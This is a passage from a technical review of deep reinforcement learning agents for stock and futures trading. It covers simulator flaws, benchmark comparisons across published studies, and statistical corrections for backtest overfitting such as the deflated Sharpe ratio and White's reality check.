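An agent can also find profits that exist only in the simulation. Suppose a stock's bid, the price at which an investor can sell immediately, stays at $99.95 all week. Its ask, the price at which an investor can buy immediately, stays at $100.05. Trades take place at one price or the other, so the recorded price moves back and forth between them. If a simulator fills every order at the recorded price, the agent can learn to buy at $99.95 and sell at $100.05, gaining 0.1% each time. In the real market, it would buy at $100.05 and sell at $99.95, losing 0.1%.

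Liang and colleagues charge 0.25% of each trade's value, which would be enough to remove that profit. But they assume the agent can complete all its trades at the closing price, and that the next day opens at the same price. If the agent's inputs include that closing price, it is trading at a price nobody could know until trading had ended.

The false profit recurs on new data, so strictly speaking this is not overfitting. It is harder to detect than overfitting because an out-of-sample backtest in the same simulator contains the same flaw. Many published descriptions also give too little detail for readers to check for it. Xia and colleagues surveyed 80 language-model trading systems and found explicit transaction costs reported for 47, and the method of carrying out orders also reported for 47. Some of the other systems may have handled these properly even though their descriptions don't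 mention it.

### Artificial markets with a known best strategy

An agent may fail on real prices because the algorithm could not learn or because the market contained nothing to learn. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by creating an artificial market whose best strategy they can calculate.

Chaouki, Hardiman and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Deterministic Portfolio Optimization*, tested DDPG in three such markets. Each has a signal p that fades gradually and predicts the next return r:

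pₜ₊₁ = 0.9pₜ + random shock

rₜ₊₁ = pₜ + noise

The agent sees the signal and its current position, and its best strategy depends on the costs and limits. If the cost grows with the square of the trade's size, the agent should move only part of the way to its ideal position at each step. If the cost is proportional to the trade's size, it should not trade when its position is already close to the ideal. If it has a limit on its position instead of a penalty for risk, it should trade all the way to the limit when the signal is strong enough and otherwise do nothing.

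In each market, the researchers trained 16 agents with different seeds and tested them on new simulated series. They first calculated training rewards from the signal alone, then repeated the experiment with noise in the returns. The table shows the average reward per step.

| Market | Best or near-best strategy | Average agent, no noise | Average agent, with noise | Worst agent, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
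| Squared cost, risk penalty | 0.681 | 0.665 | 0.596 | 0.415 |
| Proportional cost, risk penalty | 0.254 | 0.241 | 0.181 | 0.135 |
| Proportional cost, position limit | 0.901 | 0.856 | 0.842 | 0.803 |

Without noise, the average agent came within about 5% of the best strategy in every market. With noise, it fell 12% short in the first market and 29% short in the second, and the worst agents missed about 40% or more of the available reward. The noisy results for the third market include only the agents whose training converged. Without an extra penalty that the researchers designed for this market, half of the agents diverged even when there was no noise.

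These conditions were favorable to the agents. In the first two markets, the noise had ten times the standard deviation of the signal, so the signal explained about 1% of the variation in returns. If each step were a day, a signal that strong would allow a Sharpe ratio of about 1.6 before costs. The agents also received the signal directly, whereas an agent in a real market must first find one.

Brini and Tantari made the task harder by showing their agents only the latest return and their current position. The benchmark was the best strategy, which used the signals hidden from the agents. They trained 20 agents of each type on up to 300,000 simulated steps and tested them on new series from the same market. On average, DQN agents came close to the benchmark's profit. Agents that used the older form of Q-learning, which stores its estimates in a table, barely reached half the benchmark's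 profit, and many hardly traded. Their lower profit was due to the table-based method, since the market and the amount of data were the same.

In other experiments, Brini and Tantari weakened the link between the signals and returns, which lowered the Sharpe ratios of both the benchmark and the agents. An agent whose low ratio matches the benchmark's has still learned all it could from the signals. Brini and Tantari also gave returns fat tails, which meant the benchmark was no longer optimal, and the DQN agents earned at least as much profit as it did.

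With real prices, nobody knows the best possible result on future data, but the best trades on the training data are known in hindsight, so training results can reveal some failures to learn. Liang and colleagues found that DDPG and PPO performed poorly even on their training data, which suggests a problem with the algorithms or their settings. If an agent earns a high reward in training but does poorly on new data, that suggests overfitting or a change in the market instead.

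The artificial markets show that these algorithms can learn to trade when they have enough data. DQN needed about 150,000 steps in a market whose rules never changed. At one step per trading day, that is roughly 600 years of prices for a single asset.

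## How have trained agents done on data they had not seen?

Most agents trained on stock prices have made money in later years, but stocks mostly rose in those years, so an investor with no strategy would have made money too. A better test is whether the agent does better than simply buying the same stocks in equal amounts, and stock-trading agents have usually done about as well or worse. The strongest favourable result comes from futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date.

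### Profits that faded during the test

Velay, Doan and colleagues (2023) ran one of the broadest comparisons in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning approaches to Online Portfolio Management*. They combined four algorithms (PPO, DDPG, A2C and SAC) with four rewards and four kinds of input: the latest day's prices and volumes, a full month of them, a selection of days from the past month, and technical indicators. They trained each of the 64 combinations with five seeds, for a total of 320 agents.

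The agents trained on prices from 2010 to 2020 for companies that belonged to the S&P 500 in January 2023. During training, the researchers drew the 20 stocks in each portfolio at random. They set aside 60-day stretches of the same years for validation, used them to choose the hyperparameters, and kept the version of each agent that did best on them. Then they backtested all 320 agents on data from 2021 and 2022.

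The ten best combinations gained between 23% and 28% on average over the two years, and only one of the 64 lost money on average. The benchmark lost 2%. It was a mean-variance portfolio, which sets its weights from estimates of each stock's average return and how the stocks move together.

These gains are weak evidence of trading skill, because Velay and colleagues picked the 20 test stocks by hand for "moderate to high returns" in the test period. An agent that spread its money among them at random would probably have made a profit too. The researchers don't report the return of an equal-weighted portfolio of the same stocks, which would have shown how much of the gain came from how they chose the stocks. They also don't state a trading cost.

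The agents did worse in the backtest than in validation. Their information ratio, which is the average return above the benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that difference, was only about 0.6 times its validation value. For each of the ten best combinations, the ratio averaged about 0.05 and fell by 0.004 to 0.007 a month. If the decline was steady, a fall of 0.005 a month would take the ratio from about 0.11 to zero in two years. Some agents never changed their holdings, so they had apparently learned which stocks did best in the training years and kept them.

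Part of the drop between validation and backtest was to be expected, because the researchers chose the agents by their validation results and the validation periods came from the same years as the training data. Neither fact explains why performance kept falling during the backtest. But all 320 agents were tested on the same two years, a strong one for US stocks followed by a weak one, so the monthly decline is a single observation about one sequence of markets.

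The choice of input affected returns most. Agents that saw only the latest prices did best, and those that saw technical indicators did much worse. The choice of reward made almost no difference to the average return.

### Equal weighting is hard to beat

In *AI-Driven Portfolio Management*, a master's thesis from the University of Turku, Aarnio (2025) trained PPO, A2C and DDPG agents to divide an account among ten large US companies, including Apple, Walmart and Nvidia. The training data ran from 2010 to 2019 and the test data from 2020 to 2024, with a cost of 0.1% of each trade. The benchmark, which Velay and colleagues left out, put a tenth of the account into each stock and restored those weights every day.

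| Strategy | Growth per year | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 20.9% | 1.08 | 30.7% |
| DDPG | 19.6% | 0.92 | 32.5% |
| A2C | 17.6% | 0.84 | 33.4% |
| PPO | 17.1% | 0.81 | 31.9% |

Equal weighting came first on every measure, but the gaps in the Sharpe ratio, which ranged from 0.16 to 0.27, are small for a five-year test. Aarnio's significance test gives p-values of 0.46 to 0.51. A rough calculation also suggests the gaps could be due to chance. If an agent's returns have a correlation of 0.9 with the benchmark's, the standard error of the difference between their Sharpe ratios is about 0.2 after five years. Aarnio also retrained the agents for a shorter time with several seeds, and their median Sharpe ratios again clustered around the benchmark's.

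The agents spent 15 to 34 times as much on trading as the benchmark. DDPG changed its holdings almost every day, while PPO mostly switched between two portfolios, one of which was close to equally weighted.

Equal weighting has an advantage when data are scarce, because it estimates nothing and so can't overfit.

Lavko, Klein and Walther (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Portfolio Allocation*, compared agents with equal weighting in more markets. They sorted large US and European companies into ten groups of 50 or 100, such as growth companies or recent winners, and added a set of 11 US funds that each follow one sector. They trained five algorithms on each of these 11 datasets, using data from 2009 onwards, then tested them on 2019 and 2020. The portfolios changed once a month, and each trade cost 0.1% of its value.

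Lavko and colleagues tested 55 pairs of an algorithm and a dataset. The agent had a higher Sharpe ratio than a minimum-variance portfolio, which aims to minimize fluctuations, in 47 pairs, but it beat equal weighting in only 22. Agents beat equal weighting more often on European stocks (13 of 25 pairs) than on US stocks (7 of 25). Most of the gaps were below 0.1, which is hard to distinguish from zero with two years of returns, and the paper describes the comparison with equal weighting as "largely tied". A conventional portfolio based on known patterns in stock returns, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep rising, beat the agent in all 55 pairs.

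### One agent trained a hundred times

Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026) trained the same PPO agent 100 times with different random seeds in *Beyond Model Capacity*, to account for chance differences between runs. The agent chose 15 of 103 Taiwanese stocks every day, and each purchase or sale cost 0.15% of its value. The training data covered 2016 to 2021, the validation data 2022 to 2024, and the test data January 2025 to July 2026.

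To measure skill in choosing stocks, they also created 200 portfolios of 15 random stocks that changed at random times but traded as much as the agents did.

| Strategy | Return after costs | Return before costs | Number that beat buy-and-hold after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying all 103 stocks equally and holding them | 240% | 241% | |
| PPO agents (median) | 190% | 219% | 29 of 100 |
| Random portfolios (median) | 189% | 217% | 23 of 200 |
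| The 15 stocks with the highest 60-day return | 308% | 351% | |

The agents did about as well as random choice. Before costs, a randomly selected agent had a 52% chance of beating a random portfolio, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 60%. The agents may have had modest skill, but not enough to cover trading costs. Their stocks earned 0.015% a day more than the average stock, while trading cost the median agent 0.028% a day. Even if trading had been free, only 39 of the 100 agents would have beaten buy-and-hold.

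All these returns are too high in absolute terms because the 103 stocks all have a price for every day since 2016, which excludes companies that failed during that time. The comparison between agents and random portfolios is more reliable because both were limited to the same surviving companies.

Returns varied widely between runs. Two of the 100 agents returned 1,128% and 2,222%, and reporting only one of them would have made the results look impressive. Even among five runs with the same seed, final returns differed by as much as 390 percentage points.

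Tuning improved agents' validation results but made little difference in the test. Lin and colleagues trained 100 agents, tuned eight hyperparameters, and trained another 100 with the best settings. The number that beat an equal-weighted portfolio on the validation years rose from 67 to 86, but the number that beat buy-and-hold in the test rose only from 29 to 35, a difference that chance could easily produce. Validation did help in deciding when to stop training. Without it, only 18 of the first 100 agents would have beaten buy-and-hold in the test, instead of 29.

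These agents did badly on their training data too, so overfitting does not explain their poor test results. Buying and holding 15 random stocks typically returned 377% over the training years, while the median agent returned 116%. An agent that had memorised the price history would have done far better than either. The researchers then trained the same network to imitate the rule in the last row of the table, and 25 of 32 such networks beat buy-and-hold in the test. They had chosen the rule because they knew it had worked in the test period, so this is not evidence of a profitable strategy, but it shows that the network could represent one. When they continued training eight of these networks with PPO, the number that beat buy-and-hold fell from seven to three.

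One likely cause is the randomness of the agent's actions during training. This randomness more than doubled how much the imitating networks traded, but barely changed which stocks they held on average. This kind of failure to learn requires a better training method, whereas the unchanging portfolios that Velay and colleagues saw suggest overfitting.

Results from a single run can be misleading. *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026) compares its own system with several others, including one that uses PPO to search for formulas that predict returns. The PPO method was the strongest competitor with one seed, but over three seeds its Sharpe ratio averaged −0.76, with a standard deviation of 2.20. The paper's main results, including those for its own system, still come from a single seed.

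### The strongest favourable results

Zhang, Zohren and Roberts (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, tested three algorithms (DQN, A2C and policy gradient) on 50 futures contracts in commodities, stock indices, bonds and currencies. Policy gradient is a simpler method that learns the policy without a critic. They trained one model for each of the four groups of contracts on all data since 2005, used it unchanged for up to five years, and then retrained it. The test ran from 2011 to 2019.

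They compared the agents with always holding the contracts and with a momentum rule. The rule buys a contract if its price rose over the past year, and otherwise sells it short, which earns a profit if the price falls. The table gives Sharpe ratios after trading costs.

| Contracts | Always hold | Momentum rule | DQN | A2C | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commodities | −0.73 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
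| Stock indices | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Bonds | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Currencies | −0.35 | −0.31 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| All 50 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 1.29 | 1.05 | 0.75 |

DQN beat the momentum rule in every group. With more than eight years of data, the standard error of each ratio is about 0.34, so the 1.29 for all contracts is nearly four standard errors above zero, which a single strategy would rarely reach by luck. DQN and A2C also stayed profitable when the researchers raised the trading cost to 0.25% of each trade's value.

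Several features of the design may have helped. Each model learned from many contracts at once, which gave it more varied examples than a single price history. The agents could profit from falling prices as well as rising ones. Their discount factor was only 0.3, so a reward three days further ahead counted for less than 3% of its size. This makes the task closer to predicting the next day's return while allowing for trading costs, which is presumably easier to learn from limited data than long-term planning.

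However, Zhang, Zohren and Roberts do not say how many seeds they used or how many settings they tried. The 50 contracts also cover fewer than 50 separate markets. For instance, three of the 11 stock-index contracts follow the S&P 500. On stock indices, the only group comparable to the stock studies above, always holding beat all three agents.

Among recent favourable studies, *Portfolio Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Context Rollout* (Bendatu and Lu, 2026) has one of the broader tests. Bendatu and Lu trained PPO agents on data from 2009 to 2017, using plausible alternative returns as well as the recorded ones, and tested them on 31 portfolios of US stocks and funds from 2020 to 2023. Compared with conventional strategies and other agents, their method raised the Sharpe ratio by up to 76% and reduced the largest fall from a peak by up to 53%. These figures describe the best comparison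 rather than the typical one. The portfolios also share the same four years of the same country's markets, so their results are far from independent.

Other favourable results have weaker designs:

- *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading* (2026) gives an annual return of 55.5% for DDPG in 2019 and 2020. The stocks all had complete price histories from 2000 to 2020, which excludes companies that failed, and the paper acknowledges both this bias and the lack of results across several runs.
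- *Attention-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Portfolio Optimization* (2025) gives PPO a Sharpe ratio of 0.73 on S&P 500 stocks, against 0.66 for buy-and-hold. Tuning raised it to 0.78, but the researchers chose the tuned settings by their results on the test data, so that figure is no longer out-of-sample.
- *Deep Policy Gradient Methods in Commodity Markets* (2023), a thesis, found Sharpe ratios 83% higher on average than buy-and-hold for European natural gas futures from 2017 to 2022. That is a single market, and the period includes the energy crisis of 2021 and 2022, when gas prices moved to extremes.

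More demanding designs are possible. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026), for example, describes 22 consecutive six-month tests with nine seeds in each.

### The overall pattern and what goes unpublished

Overall, the literature looks more favourable than the careful tests above. In a review by Hoque and colleagues, the 45 articles on portfolio management generally reported modest gains over traditional methods, and most of the 62 on algorithmic trading reported substantial gains. The largest reported gains were in market making, which means continuously offering to buy and sell an asset and earning the difference between the two prices.

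A market maker makes many small trades, so an agent can plausibly learn this task from a short history. But the agent's profit also depends on which of its offers other traders would have accepted. A simulator can easily get that wrong, so some of the advantage may exist only in simulation.

Hoque and colleagues also found no clear relationship between the size of the gain and either the length of the training period or the type of algorithm. This is weak evidence that more data would not help, because the studies differ in markets, benchmarks and costs. The reviewers tried to confirm their findings on a synthetic dataset, but they had built it to reproduce the patterns in the literature, so the results were bound to agree.

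Publication bias arises when researchers and journals are more likely to publish successes than failures. Suppose 100 teams had each trained one of the Taiwanese agents and published only if it beat buy-and-hold. A reviewer would see 29 favourable papers, one of them with a return of 2,222%, and none of the other 71 results. Averaging the published results would not correct the error, because all of them were selected for beating buy-and-hold. A master's thesis is probably less affected, because the student has to submit it whatever the result.

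Nobody has measured this bias for trading agents, but there is evidence from related research. Deep, Deep and Lamptey (2025), in *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading*, cite a study by McLean and Pontiff of 97 published patterns that seemed to predict stock returns. Profits from these patterns were 26% lower outside the original sample and 58% lower after publication. Even a real pattern may therefore become less profitable once other investors can read about it.

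Deep, Deep and Lamptey trained an agent to choose which of five hand-written trading rules to follow for 100 US stocks, and tested it over 34 successive periods between 2015 and 2024. It earned 0.55% a year after costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.33 and a p-value of 0.34. The researchers contrast this with the 15% to 30% a year that they consider typical of published claims. Results like this often go unpublished. The agent made its money in the volatile years from 2020 and lost slightly before that.

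### Which design choices go with good results?

The main studies differ in several respects at once, so no single difference can explain their results.

| Study | Test data | Runs of each configuration | Cost of a trade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velay and colleagues | 20 US stocks, 2021–2022 | 5 | None stated | Ahead of a mean-variance portfolio, but fading |
| Aarnio | 10 US stocks, 2020–2024 | Several, in a shorter version | 0.1% | Slightly behind equal weighting |
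| Lavko and colleagues | 11 US and European datasets, 2019–2020 | One result reported | 0.1% | About level with equal weighting |
| Lin and colleagues | 103 Taiwanese stocks, 2025–2026 | 100 | 0.15% | Behind buy-and-hold |
| Zhang, Zohren and Roberts | 50 futures, 2011–2019 | Not stated | 0.2% in training | Ahead of holding and momentum |

The choice of benchmark has the clearest effect on how successful an agent looks. The agents that Lavko, Klein and Walther trained look successful compared with a minimum-variance portfolio but ordinary compared with an equal-weighted one. A mean-variance portfolio is easy to beat because it relies on the same poorly estimated average returns that mislead the agents, so beating only that benchmark is weak evidence that an agent is worth using.

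Results also depend on the type of market. In a rising stock market, an agent that must stay invested can beat buy-and-hold only by choosing better stocks, and each trade costs money. Currencies and commodities had no such upward trend from 2011 to 2019, so holding them was a poor strategy and an agent that could sell short had more to gain. This could explain much of the contrast between the futures and stock results, but it doesn't explain why the futures agents beat the momentum rule.

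Stock studies with good results also tend to use tests that overstate the agent's skill, because the researchers either picked stocks that had done well or tuned the agent on the test period. Trading costs explain less of the difference between good and bad results than one might expect. The futures agents made a profit after costs, and most of the Taiwanese agents would have trailed buy-and-hold even with no costs.

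The number of repeated runs may matter most in judging how far to trust a result. The study with 100 runs had clearly unfavourable results, while the best of the favourable studies does not report how many runs it used. Repeating the futures experiment with many seeds, and reporting every setting tried, would show whether its advantage comes from the method or from one lucky set of agents.

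## How does choosing the best of many backtests produce false winners?

If a researcher backtests 50 trading agents that have no skill, the best may look outstanding by luck. With one year of data and independent results, the best of the 50 has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 2.3, although its true ratio is zero. Bailey and colleagues calculated how large this effect is and how many years of data are needed to limit it.

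### The expected best of N trials

An agent without skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, so its backtested ratio over y years is pure estimation error, roughly normal with a mean of zero and a standard error of 1/√y. Choosing the best of N independent backtests of such agents is equivalent to choosing the highest of N random draws from that distribution.

Let Φ⁻¹(p) be the value that a standard normal draw stays below with probability p. A first guess for the highest of N draws is Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), the level that one draw in N exceeds on average. The true average is somewhat higher, because the highest draw can exceed this level by a lot but rarely falls far below it. For large N, the highest draw follows a known shape called the Gumbel distribution, which gives its average as

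M ≈ 0.423 Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

where e is about 2.718 and 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, the mean of the standard Gumbel distribution. The expected Sharpe ratio of the winner is M/√y. For ten trials, M = 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79 = 1.57. The exact average is 1.54, so the approximation is already close.

M is at most √(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. For any positive number t, e^(t × highest draw) is at most the sum of e^(t × draw) over all N draws, and that sum averages N × e^(t²/2). Because the exponential function curves upwards, e^(tM) can't exceed this average either. Taking logarithms gives M ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2, and the right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N). The draws don't need to be independent, so the limit also holds for correlated trials.

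| Independent trials | Expected best ratio, 87 days | 1 year | 5 years | Years until the expected best falls to 1 | Upper limit on those years, 2 ln N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 45 | 4.6 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| 50 | 4.7 | 2.28 | 1.02 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.7 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 | 13.8 |

Hyperparameter searches commonly run 50 trials. Gort and colleagues trained their agents on 87 days of prices. If 50 agents with no skill were backtested on that much data, the best would have an expected annualized Sharpe ratio of 4.7.

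Most of the rise in the expected best Sharpe ratio comes from the first few dozen trials. Going from 10 trials to 1,000 only about doubles it. A strategy with seven yes-or-no settings has 128 versions, and on one year of data the best of them has an expected Sharpe ratio of 2.6.

### The minimum backtest length

Setting M/√y equal to a target ratio and solving for y gives what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length:

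y = (M / target)² < 2 ln N / target²

If a researcher tests 45 independent, worthless strategies on five years of data, the best one has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1. It exceeds 1 only about 44% of the time, so Bailey and colleagues overstate the risk when they conclude that a researcher who tries more than 45 independent configurations on five years of data is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless strategy with a ratio of 1.

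A 44% chance of a false winner is still far too high for anyone about to invest. Reducing it to 5% takes a little over nine years of data. Bailey and colleagues therefore call the minimum backtest length necessary but not sufficient for avoiding overfitting.

*Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) warns against confusing this figure with the minimum track record length, which applies to a single strategy and ignores the number of trials.

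### What counts as a trial

Every result the researcher could have picked counts as a trial, and in reinforcement learning the number of trials grows quickly. Suppose someone tries ten hyperparameter settings, two rewards and three sets of inputs, trains each combination with five seeds, and saves four versions of each agent during training. That makes 10 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 1,200 agents to choose from. If their results were independent, the best would have an expected ratio of about 1.5 on five years of data.

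Seeds count as separate trials only if the researcher chooses among them, so reporting the best of five seeds counts as five trials, but reporting their average counts as one. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) cautiously counts every seed. Its eight settings allow 2,916 configurations, and with five seeds each it corrects for 14,580 trials, including combinations that nobody ran. Counting the seeds raises M only from about 3.5 to 4.0.

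Each saved version of an agent, called a checkpoint, counts as a trial when the researcher keeps the one with the best validation result. Choosing this way may well produce a better agent, but it also makes the validation result too high. Informal changes also add trials, as when a researcher sees a disappointing backtest, changes the reward and trains again.

Earlier papers add trials that are harder to count. Many studies use the same US stocks over the same years, so the total for someone who adopts the inputs that worked best in previous papers should include those papers' trials and the failures that nobody published.

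The formula's trial count applies to data used to choose among agents but not to train them. The formula does not cover training, which adjusts thousands of weights to the same prices used to compute the in-sample ratio and can raise that ratio far above M/√y. The agent in the coin-flip market, for example, reached 16 by memorising.

### Correlated trials

Agents trained on the same data often make similar trades, so their results are correlated and the best one stands out less. If every pair of results has a correlation of ρ, each result is the sum of luck that all the agents share and luck of its own. Shared luck raises or lowers all the results together, so picking the best agent selects only for individual luck, which has a standard deviation √(1 − ρ) times that of the whole result. The expected best result shrinks by the same factor.

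For 50 trials with a correlation of 0.5, M falls from 2.28 to 1.61, about the same as for 11 independent trials. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 0.72. However, correlation doesn't remove the luck that the trials share, so fifty nearly identical agents that all did well in the same bull market provide little more evidence than one such agent.

Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, had language models propose about a hundred trading strategies per search and estimated that these amounted to 6 to 8 independent strategies. In typical searches with one of the two models, about 62% of the strategies had returns that correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of an earlier strategy.

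A different measure, based on the average correlation between candidates, gave about 23 effective trials for the searches that ran without correction for the number of trials. On one year of data, the expected best ratio is 1.4 for 7 trials, 2.0 for 23 and 2.5 for 100, so whether a result looks lucky can depend on the measure. Reporting the correction for both the full count and an effective count would show readers how much the result depends on the count used.

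### A profitable calendar rule for random prices

Bailey and colleagues demonstrated the selection effect with rules that trade once a month. Each rule specifies which business day to enter, how many days to hold, how large a loss triggers an early exit, and whether to buy or sell short. Combining 22 entry days, 20 holding periods, ten loss limits and two directions gives 8,800 rules.

Every rule was tested on 1,000 days of random prices, about four years, with no calendar effect. The best rule, which had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, was to buy on the 11th business day and hold for four days, selling early after a moderate loss. A standard test that ignores the other rules would give a worthless rule less than a 1% chance of doing this well.

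If the 8,800 rules were independent, the best would have an expected ratio of about 1.9. The actual best was 1.27, which is what about 100 independent rules would produce. This makes sense because similar rules, such as holding for four days and holding for five, give similar results. However, a single random series gives only a rough estimate of the effective number of independent rules.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016), in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets*, ran a similar search on another random series and tested the best rule on new data. Its ratio was 1.59 in-sample and −0.18 out-of-sample. Chance could easily produce the second figure if the rule's true ratio were zero, so the result shows that the apparent skill was false, but not that the rule had become harmful.

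### Does selection predict losses?

A worthless strategy has an expected return of zero before costs, however good its backtest was. Bailey and colleagues argue that in real markets, the strategy selected for having the best backtest often has a negative expected return, because of what they call compensation effects.

In one experiment, researchers simulated random walks of 1,000 steps, picked the one with the best first half, and looked at its second half. Over many repetitions, the winner's Sharpe ratio ranged from 1.2 to 2.6 in the first half but centred on zero in the second. The researchers then shifted every path so that all of them had the same average return over their full length. After this change, the better a path did in its first half, the worse it did in its second.

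The experiment creates the reversal by shifting every path to end where it started, so a path that gains 10 points in the first half has to lose 10 in the second. Markets don't force all strategies to have the same total return. Shifting the paths also requires the second-half results, which nobody has when choosing a strategy.

A second version needs a weaker assumption, that a strategy's cumulative profit m tends to return to a long-run level μ:

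mₜ = (1 − φ)μ + φmₜ₋₁ + random shock

With φ = 0.995, the gap between m and μ shrinks on average by half after 138 steps and by about 92% after 500. A strategy chosen for its large gain starts the next period well above its long-run level, so it is likely to lose most of that gain.

Bailey and colleagues support this by noting that most hedge-fund strategies have serially correlated performance, the kind of dependence for which Lo corrected annual Sharpe ratios. In hedge funds, good months usually follow good months, whereas in the equation gains lead to losses. If cumulative profits did behave as in the equation, an investor could make money by buying the strategies with the worst records.

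A strategy's past gains can turn into losses, for example when too many investors crowd into the same trade or when a bubble bursts. An agent that learned to put everything into one booming stock is exposed to this risk. But a researcher needs evidence specific to the strategy before forecasting such a reversal. Without it, the reasonable forecast for a backtest winner with no real edge is a return of zero before trading costs and a loss equal to those costs afterwards.

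### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned the expected maximum into a significance test that also allows for returns that don't follow the bell curve. The test has two steps. The first sets a threshold, the ratio that the best of N worthless trials would reach on average:

SR₀ = √V × M

where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. The second measures how far the winner's ratio SR lies above the threshold:

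DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4) )

Here Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability, and T is the number of returns. Their skewness, g₃, is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. Their kurtosis, g₄, is 3 for the bell curve and higher for fat tails. Both Sharpe ratios are per period, so with daily returns an annual ratio must be divided by √252. Researchers usually require a DSR of at least 0.95.

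In *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), an earlier paper by Gençay, a language model wrote a hundred strategies for US stocks, and the system recorded 102 trials on data from 2017 to 2021. The best strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding the stocks in equal amounts.

For 102 trials, M is 2.54. The reported threshold of 1.21 therefore implies that the trials' annual ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48, close to the 0.45 that estimation error alone would produce over five years. The winner was (1.69 − 1.21)/0.45, or about 1.07, standard errors above the threshold, which gives a DSR of 0.86. With daily returns, skewness and kurtosis hardly change this. If it had been the only strategy tried, it would have been 3.8 standard errors above zero and passed easily. From 2022 to 2025, the winner's ratio was 0.18 and its total return was 4.7%, compared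 with 40.8% for the equal-weighted portfolio.

If the trials are independent, reaching 0.95 requires an observed ratio of about (M + 1.645)/√y. After 50 trials, the required ratio is 3.9 with one year of data and 1.8 with five. A strategy with an observed ratio of 1 would need more than 15 years of data, compared with 2.7 years if it were the only one tried.

Short tests make the threshold very high. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) counts 545 trials and has 139 test days, which puts the threshold for one of its strategies at 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year. *Alpha-R1* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to screen trading signals, reports DSRs below 0.95 on a one-year test under its highest estimate of the number of trials. It attributes this to the short test and relies on other comparisons. A low DSR on one year of data is weak evidence against a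 strategy, but it also means the test can't rule out luck.

If all the trials are equally correlated, V already reflects the correlation, because luck they share does not make their ratios differ. Replacing N with a smaller effective number of trials would then correct for the correlation twice. One consistent method is to group similar trials into clusters and take both N and V from the clusters.

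The DSR is also easy to misread. A DSR of 0.978 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equalled the threshold would have produced a lower result 97.8% of the time. *Machine Learning Enhanced Multi-Factor Quantitative Trading* (2025) reports this value after about 50 configurations, but interprets it as a 97.8% probability that the true ratio is above zero. The probability that the strategy works also depends on how common good strategies are among those that people try. López de Prado and colleagues list this confusion among the main errors in using Sharpe ratios. The 2025 paper's stated inputs also give a DSR of about 0.88, which would fail the usual test.

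### White's reality check

*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) introduced a test of whether the best strategy in a search really beats a benchmark such as buy-and-hold. The test builds artificial histories by drawing blocks of days at random from the backtest, using the same days for every strategy to preserve the correlations between them. It then subtracts each strategy's average advantage in the original backtest, so that none has a real edge, and records the best result in each artificial history. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which this result matches or exceeds the best result in the original backtest. White tried 3,654 models for forecasting the S&P 500's daily returns between June 1991 and May 1994. The best model predicted the direction correctly on 54.7% of days, against 50.8% for the benchmark. Its p-value was 0.0036 when it was treated as the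 only model tried, but 0.204 when the test accounted for the whole search.

The reality check needs no estimate of the effective number of trials, because the resampled returns preserve the correlations between strategies. It tends to be conservative, so it can miss strategies with real skill. A later version, the superior predictive ability test, reduces that problem.

### When trials go unreported

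These corrections depend on an accurate count of the agents tested. Suppose a researcher tests 50 independent agents on five years of data, finds a best Sharpe ratio of 1.3, and reports testing only five. The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) is 0.96 with N = 5, so the strategy passes, but it is only 0.74 with the true N = 50. Readers can't tell from the winner's returns that 45 agents were left out, because those returns are the same either way.

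The minimum backtest length goes wrong in the same way, since it also depends on N. White's test requires more data: the returns of every strategy, or summaries that allow the same resampling. If a researcher deleted the failed agents, nobody can run the test on the full search. *QuantCortex* (2026) therefore uses ordinary statistics when the trial history is incomplete, and describes them as conditional on the strategies in the study.

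Researchers can partly correct for trials that others have run. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1998), in *Data snooping, technical trading, rule performance, and the bootstrap*, started with an earlier study of 26 trading rules and applied the reality check to a larger set from which those rules might have come, using a century of Dow Jones prices. White also showed that one team can continue another's test without learning which strategies it tried, if the teams share the benchmark, the random draws and the running best results. They have to agree to this before they discard anything.

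A reader who doesn't know the number of trials, N, can still estimate how many it would take to produce a result by luck. The futures agents of Zhang, Zohren and Roberts had a Sharpe ratio of 1.29. If every strategy tried were worthless, it would take about 7,500 independent trials for the expected best ratio to be that high, and about 700 for a 5% chance that at least one reached it. Selection alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, unless the search was much larger than usual.

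Even a complete record would not reveal that an agent had access to future prices. Gençay planted a strategy that used the next day's return, and it had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and a DSR of 1.00.

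## How does the test period leak into training, and how is it kept out?

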